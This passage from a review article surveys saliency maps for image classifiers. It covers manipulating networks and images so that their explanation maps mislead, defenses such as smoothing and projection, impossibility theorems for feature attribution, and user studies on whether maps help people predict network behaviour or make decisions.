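| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 98.3 | 73.1 |

They also tried to swap the saliency maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that showed both. With ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM, the swap worked for 76 percent of the elephant maps and 87.5 percent of the fire truck maps, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The swap almost never worked with DenseNet-121.

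Heo and colleagues used a deletion test on one DenseNet-121 to check whether fine-tuning had changed what the network used, in which case the new maps could be right. When they removed regions in the order of the original map, the outputs of the original and manipulated networks fell almost identically. Following the new map instead lowered the outputs more slowly than removing regions at random. The manipulated network therefore still seemed to use the original regions, and its Grad-CAM map was misleading. The test covers only one network and one kind of manipulation, but it is good evidence that a map can become much less faithful while accuracy falls by about one point.

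*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) explains why this is possible. The paper assumes that real images lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in the $D$-dimensional space of pixel values, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. In the two-pixel example, the space is a plane and the surface is the line $a=b$. The data determine a network's behavior along the surface but not its gradient in other directions.

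For any classifier and any target map, there is provably another classifier that has the same outputs on the surface where the data lie, but whose gradient map there differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. Here $d$ is the dimension of the surface and $D$ is the dimension of the input space. If $d/D$ is 0.01, the root-mean-square error per pixel is at most 0.1, on maps whose scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The theorem also covers input times gradient and $\epsilon$-LRP.

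One example is a bank that weights an applicant's gender by 0.9 and income by 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add $1000\,(0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes})$ to the formula without changing any decision, because this term is always zero. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so judging by the gradient, only income and taxes now seem to matter.

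Anders and colleagues altered image classifiers so that their gradient maps took the shape of the number 42. The maps' structural similarity to the target was about 0.8, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. They propose projecting each map onto the surface of real images. This removes the free directions, and it made the maps considerably harder to manipulate. Estimating the surface for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projection also discards information. In the two-pixel example, it turns (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all into (1, 1), so the map is stable but can no longer show that the network $2a$ ignores $b$.

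A second trick, which needs no assumption about the data, is to add the same function of the image to every logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that this leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If two logits are 2 and 0, adding five times a pixel's value to both keeps their difference at 2 but raises each logit's gradient with respect to that pixel by 5. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a convolutional network altered this way to make its logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. Saliency maps computed from the logits changed, but those computed from the probabilities did not.

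The changed maps were faithful to the logits, but they did not show what determined which class the network predicted. A map of the difference between two logits would avoid this problem, because the function added to both cancels.

### Changing an image to change its map

An attacker who can't modify the network can instead alter its saliency maps by making barely visible changes to the image, as Ghorbani and Abid did in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues also chose what the new map would look like. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that its map resembled that of a cat picture, while keeping the network's output about the same. They tested six saliency methods on VGG-16, with 100 images each. The maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted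 class stayed the same, and the output typically changed by around 0.001.

Similar images can produce the same output but have very different saliency explanations, which has been attributed to curvature. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. ReLUs cause especially sharp bends because a ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, for example from −0.01 to 0.01.

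Their remedy, β-smoothing, replaces each ReLU with a softplus function while computing the map:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac1\beta\ln\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

With $\beta=1$, the same step moves the derivative only from 0.4975 to 0.5025. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, in softplus networks, the gradient's direction changes by at most an amount proportional to $\beta$ and to the distance traveled along the surface. In their experiments, smoothing largely recovered the original maps and made new attacks harder. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. Heo and colleagues could fool SmoothGrad convincingly only after giving up about 10 percent of top-five accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five highest scores).

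The argument that smoothing produces faithful maps is weaker. The attack exposes a real property of the network's gradient, whereas the smoothed map describes a softplus network that is not used to make predictions. SmoothGrad's poor IDSDS results also weaken the argument.

In *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, Lim, Lee and Kim (2021) also blame the networks more than the saliency methods. Their method, RelEx, looks for a small set of pixels that preserves the predicted class across many noisy copies of the image. In one example, an attack reduced the network's probability for "white stork" to almost zero, but the pixels in the RelEx map alone still scored 0.999. This shows that the attacked image still contained evidence for a stork, but not why the network no longer recognized one.

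Another option is to train a smoother network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of the feature maps, and reports sparse and coherent saliency maps. However, this produces a different network and does not make the original network's maps any less fragile.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from a map without knowing more about the network. This question also applies to networks that haven't been manipulated. Suppose the user sees one pixel's score and wants to know whether raising the pixel's value would raise or lower the output. The table lists points on two functions of a single pixel, and each function is a straight line between neighboring points. The pixel's current value is 1 and the baseline is 0.

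| Function | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Integrated Gradients | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | −3 |

Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both functions. Yet making the pixel brighter raises the first function's output and lowers the second's.

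The theorems apply to every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a network just adds up separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the score it would get from its own function alone. There are two further assumptions:

- The pixel can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
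- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these assumptions, any score is compatible with any behavior near the image. It follows that, for any rule that uses only the scores to choose between two behaviors,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

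Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first behavior is true, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right when the second is true. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

This rules out a guarantee that holds for every network in the class. The scores in the table are still correct, since both functions rose by 1 from the baseline. If the network is known to be linear, these methods still recover its behavior exactly. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, though how small depends on the network. The theorems don't cover methods that lack completeness, such as RISE, but that alone doesn't make those methods reliable.

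Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether saliency methods do better on trained networks than in the worst case, using convolutional networks with average accuracies of 99 percent on digits, 90 percent on clothing and 80 percent on CIFAR-10. They used each method to predict whether raising a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. All the methods they tried, including the plain gradient, did about as well as guessing on all three datasets, so high accuracy on the digits evidently didn't help. The test is harsh because it concerns single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions.

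The alternative they recommend is to ask the network directly. If its output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, then $n$ random changes to a pixel within a range $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five evaluations give a 92 percent chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and for ten pixels it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to exceed 90 percent.

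*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and a positive result for methods that score groups. Grouping helps in the two-pixel example because the pair $\{a,b\}$ has a total gradient of 2 in all three networks, which differ only in how that total is divided between the two pixels.

### When the shortcut stops working

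Performance is most informative on data where a suspected shortcut no longer works. Let $a$ be 1 if an X-ray shows a lesion and $b$ be 1 if it carries a particular hospital's marker. A network diagnoses disease if its logit is above 0.5. In the original data, $a$ and $b$ always agree. In the new data, all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, so the marker is unrelated to the disease.

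| Logit | Accuracy on original data (%) | Accuracy on new data (%) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 100 | 100 | (2, 0) |
| $2b$ | 100 | 50 | (0, 2) |
| $a+b$ | 100 | 75 | (1, 1) |
| $1.6a+0.4b$ | 100 | 100 | (1.6, 0.4) |

The second and third networks lose accuracy on the new data, which shows that they relied on the marker, provided nothing else about the images has changed. Making the opponent invisible similarly revealed that a Pong agent had been following the opponent's paddle. If a network keeps perfect accuracy, the marker never decides its answer on these images, but the network may still use it. The last network's logit, for example, still depends on the marker, so a faithful map should give the marker a small score.

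The test also does not check the saliency method or show which pixels within the lesion a network uses. If two of those pixels always have the same value, two networks can each rely on a different one and still perform equally well.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports a stricter version of the finding that agents with similar scores can have different attention. The paper uses formal verification to confirm that several agents behave identically in their original environment. Their saliency maps differed, and so did their behavior once the environment changed. The paper treats this difference in behavior as an objective way to judge explanations when agents are otherwise indistinguishable, but so far it shows only that the agents differed internally, as their maps had suggested. To support a particular map, a researcher would have to use it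 to predict which change would make that agent fail. The paper leaves the link between maps and specific changes to future work.

Removing the marker lowers the logit by 0, 2, 1 and 0.4 in the four X-ray networks, which matches the second number in each gradient. Unlike accuracy, this deletion test of one region distinguishes the first network from the last.

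## Do saliency maps help people perform a task?

A saliency map can be faithful to a network without helping the person viewing it. Researchers have to measure how well people do a task with and without maps to find out whether the maps help. Some experiments ask people to predict what a network will do or to find its faults. Others ask people to identify what is in an image, using the network as an aid. Maps help more often with tasks about the network than with identifying images.

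### Predicting what a network will recognize

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps let people predict a network's output. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to detect 20 kinds of object in photographs, but deliberately did not maximize its accuracy, so that participants could learn about its weaknesses as well as its strengths. They divided 64 people with a technical background into four groups, which saw saliency maps, bar charts of the network's scores, both, or neither. Each person was in only one group, so nothing they learned from the maps could carry over to a condition without maps.

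Participants worked through 14 new photographs, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse". With each one, they saw 12 similar training pictures and the network's results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. The groups with maps saw an LRP map for every training picture but never for the new photograph. Participants then listed features they thought the network responded to, predicted whether it would detect the animal, and rated their confidence. Each correct prediction earned an extra 50 pence.

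People who saw maps predicted correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who didn't (p = 0.045). That gap is less than one photograph out of 14. The score charts made no significant difference, and confidence was similar in all four groups. The new photographs included six correct detections, four misses and four false alarms, so someone who always answered "yes" would have been right on 10 of the 14, or 71 percent. People who saw maps scored below that on average, though participants didn't know the mix.

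Participants did worse on photographs the network got wrong. Across all groups, they answered correctly for 79.4 percent of the correct detections, 46.9 percent of the false alarms and 36.7 percent of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2 percent for false alarms and 43.8 percent for misses, apparently for participants who saw saliency maps. If so, and if the groups were equal in size, nearly all of the maps' benefit came from photographs the network got wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to compare kinds of outcome.

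The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9 percent of the features they named were ones a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or fur. Among those who didn't, the figure was 54.6 percent, and they more often mentioned general properties such as the background or color.

Noticing the legs might not help much with prediction, for several reasons. The map doesn't show how far the network's score would fall if the legs were hidden. When the network misses a horse, the map is nearly blank because there was little evidence to highlight, so it can't show the reason for the miss. Blur and poor contrast affect the whole picture, but a map can only mark places, so it may distract people from these problems.

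### Judging the network or judging the image

One experiment with one network and two kinds of animal can't show whether saliency maps help in general. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. Of the 47 that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found that the maps made people perform worse. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find different effects in different conditions. They are a rough guide, since only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

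The task made more difference than the saliency method did:

| What people had to do | Usual result with saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Find a bias or bug in the network | Benefit, with the most consistent evidence |
| Learn how the network correctly separates similar classes | Benefit, in two studies |
| Understand why the network confuses similar classes | No benefit |
| Classify everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
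| Classify difficult images, including medical ones | Mostly no benefit, sometimes harm |
| Learn to tell unfamiliar categories apart | Benefit in a later test |

Maps mostly helped people judge the network when its answer was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when the answer was right. This makes sense because a map that highlights snow can show that a wolf detector is unreliable, but it would only mislead someone trying to learn what a wolf looks like.

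*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) offers a further explanation for the pattern in judgments of the network. People tend to assume that a network will correctly classify the images they find easy themselves. In the paper's experiments, saliency maps weakened this assumption, and participants became better at predicting the network's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers. A map can therefore make people more skeptical of a network without making them much better at telling its errors from its correct answers.

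The choice of comparison also affects whether maps appear useful. In one study that Müller reviewed, the possible answers had labels such as "class 1", so participants could distinguish them only by their maps. They did better than random guessing, but this is a very weak standard. Plain maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, though Müller warns that researchers often design such studies to make a new method look good.

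### Do better scores go with more useful maps?

A few studies measured human benefit and automatic scores for the same saliency methods. The largest, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), recruited 1,150 online participants for three tasks. Each task used a different network. One distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background of the picture, another separated the leaves of two plant families, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants studied pictures with the network's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for new pictures, which were shown without maps so that a map couldn't give the answer away.

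The table shows the accuracy of people who trained with maps divided by that of people who trained without them. For example, average accuracy on the huskies and wolves was about 82 percent with Grad-CAM and 62 percent without maps, a ratio of 1.34. The control map highlights conspicuous parts of the picture without using the network.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
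| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Three methods helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, three with the leaves, and none with the foxes. The ranking of the methods also changed between tasks. The plain gradient was among the worst for the huskies and wolves but among the best for the leaves.

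Colin and colleagues found that a method's deletion score was weakly, and possibly negatively, related to its usefulness, and some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores. They conclude that focusing strongly on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. But the deletion score also reflects how a network reacts to unfamiliar, damaged images, so their result is stronger evidence against the score than against faithfulness.

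Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, report correlations between the plausibility scores of saliency maps and people's accuracy on a task. People saw a picture with ResNet-34's answer and confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. For Grad-CAM on 150 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, the correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for overlap with the object's box, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a pass-or-fail version of the overlap test. For Extremal Perturbation, and for both methods on pictures of dog breeds, all the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

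Even 0.22 means that the score accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's accuracy. The true relation could be somewhat stronger, because as few as two people judged each combination of picture and map. Random error in two measurements shrinks the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no error. If both were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.22. Automatic faithfulness scores can also be statistically unreliable for individual maps, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. However, noise can't turn a true correlation near zero into a useful one, and most of the correlations that Nguyen and colleagues found were near zero.

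### Varying only the correctness of the map

Saliency methods also differ in how their maps look, so comparisons between methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by making the heatmaps themselves. They drew 200-point curves that wandered at random, and added a peak for class A or a valley for class B at a random place. A simulated classifier always gave the correct class. The heatmap marked the location of the peak or valley, but not which of the two it was. The researchers then shifted the highlighted area sideways so that 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped the peak or valley.

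They assigned each of 200 participants to one of these levels. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more, with the heatmaps still visible, and described the pattern they thought the classifier used. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Highlight on the right place | Mean accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
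|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The correctness of the heatmaps clearly affected participants' accuracy, but the effect was uneven across levels. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 percent correctness than at 85 percent, and a further drop to 55 percent made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive. Results also varied widely between people. With fully correct heatmaps, some participants did very well while others stayed near chance. At the two lowest levels of correctness, nobody got more than 75 percent right.

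This may help explain the weak correlations for real saliency methods. If two methods are both above or both below the level of faithfulness that people need, their automatic scores can differ even though the methods are equally useful. But the level could be quite different for photographs. Baer and colleagues chose curves so that participants couldn't recognize the answer on their own, whereas people often can with a picture of a dog.

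### Faithful but unhelpful, unfaithful but convincing

The fox task shows how a faithful map can fail to help. If the network tells the two species apart by ear shape, a faithful map highlights the ears of both, but a viewer still doesn't know which shape indicates a kit fox. Colin and colleagues describe this as showing "where" without "what". They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The correlation was strong but based on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The experiment with curves had a similar problem, because even with a perfect heatmap, participants had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered.

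Conversely, a map can seem informative without depending on the network. Nguyen and colleagues included maps that just mark the most conspicuous object. They also showed people the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. The table gives people's average accuracy, in percent, on a mix of ordinary pictures and pictures altered to fool the network.

| Shown with the network's answer and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
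|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The conspicuous-object maps did about as well as Grad-CAM, so faithfulness evidently mattered little for this task. On the altered pictures of dogs, showing people a heatmap or similar pictures tended to make them accept the network's wrong answers.

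A little probability shows why a neat map can persuade people when it shouldn't. After seeing a map, the odds that the network is right should become

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{map}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{map}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose the network is right 73 percent of the time, and its map covers the main object in 90 percent of cases whether it is right or wrong. The ratio of the two rates is then 1, so seeing such a map should leave the viewer's estimate at 73 percent. But a viewer who assumes that only 30 percent of wrong answers come with such a map will triple the odds and arrive at 89 percent. The viewer can make this mistake even if the map is perfectly faithful, because whether it covers the main object doesn't depend on whether the network is right.

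### Satisfaction without better decisions

Doctors show the same gap between impression and performance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heatmaps. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but this count doesn't always separate the effect of the explanation from that of the network's answer. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the network's answer, and 88.5 percent with a SmoothGrad map as well. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31 percent of the changes doctors made to their decisions after seeing the maps were for the worse.

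In the review's one real-time trial in an emergency department, 45 physicians received a network's chest X-ray predictions along with Grad-CAM maps. The network was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. In another study, more detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy.

Ratings and performance can differ because a rating records whether a map seemed clear or matched the viewer's expectations, and viewers usually can't tell whether a map is faithful. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. In the captioned-picture experiment of Kim and colleagues, too, people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Saliency maps don't always get high ratings, though. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision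 support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave them the lowest average satisfaction score of all the techniques tested. One surgeon complained that a map showed where the network was looking but not whether it was confident.

Some experiments may also have missed real benefits. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) argues that true-or-false and multiple-choice questions are too crude, because people can guess correctly and can't express a second choice. It asked participants how likely they thought each label was. This approach could detect small benefits that cruder questions miss, but missed benefits wouldn't explain why extra detail made some clinicians less accurate.
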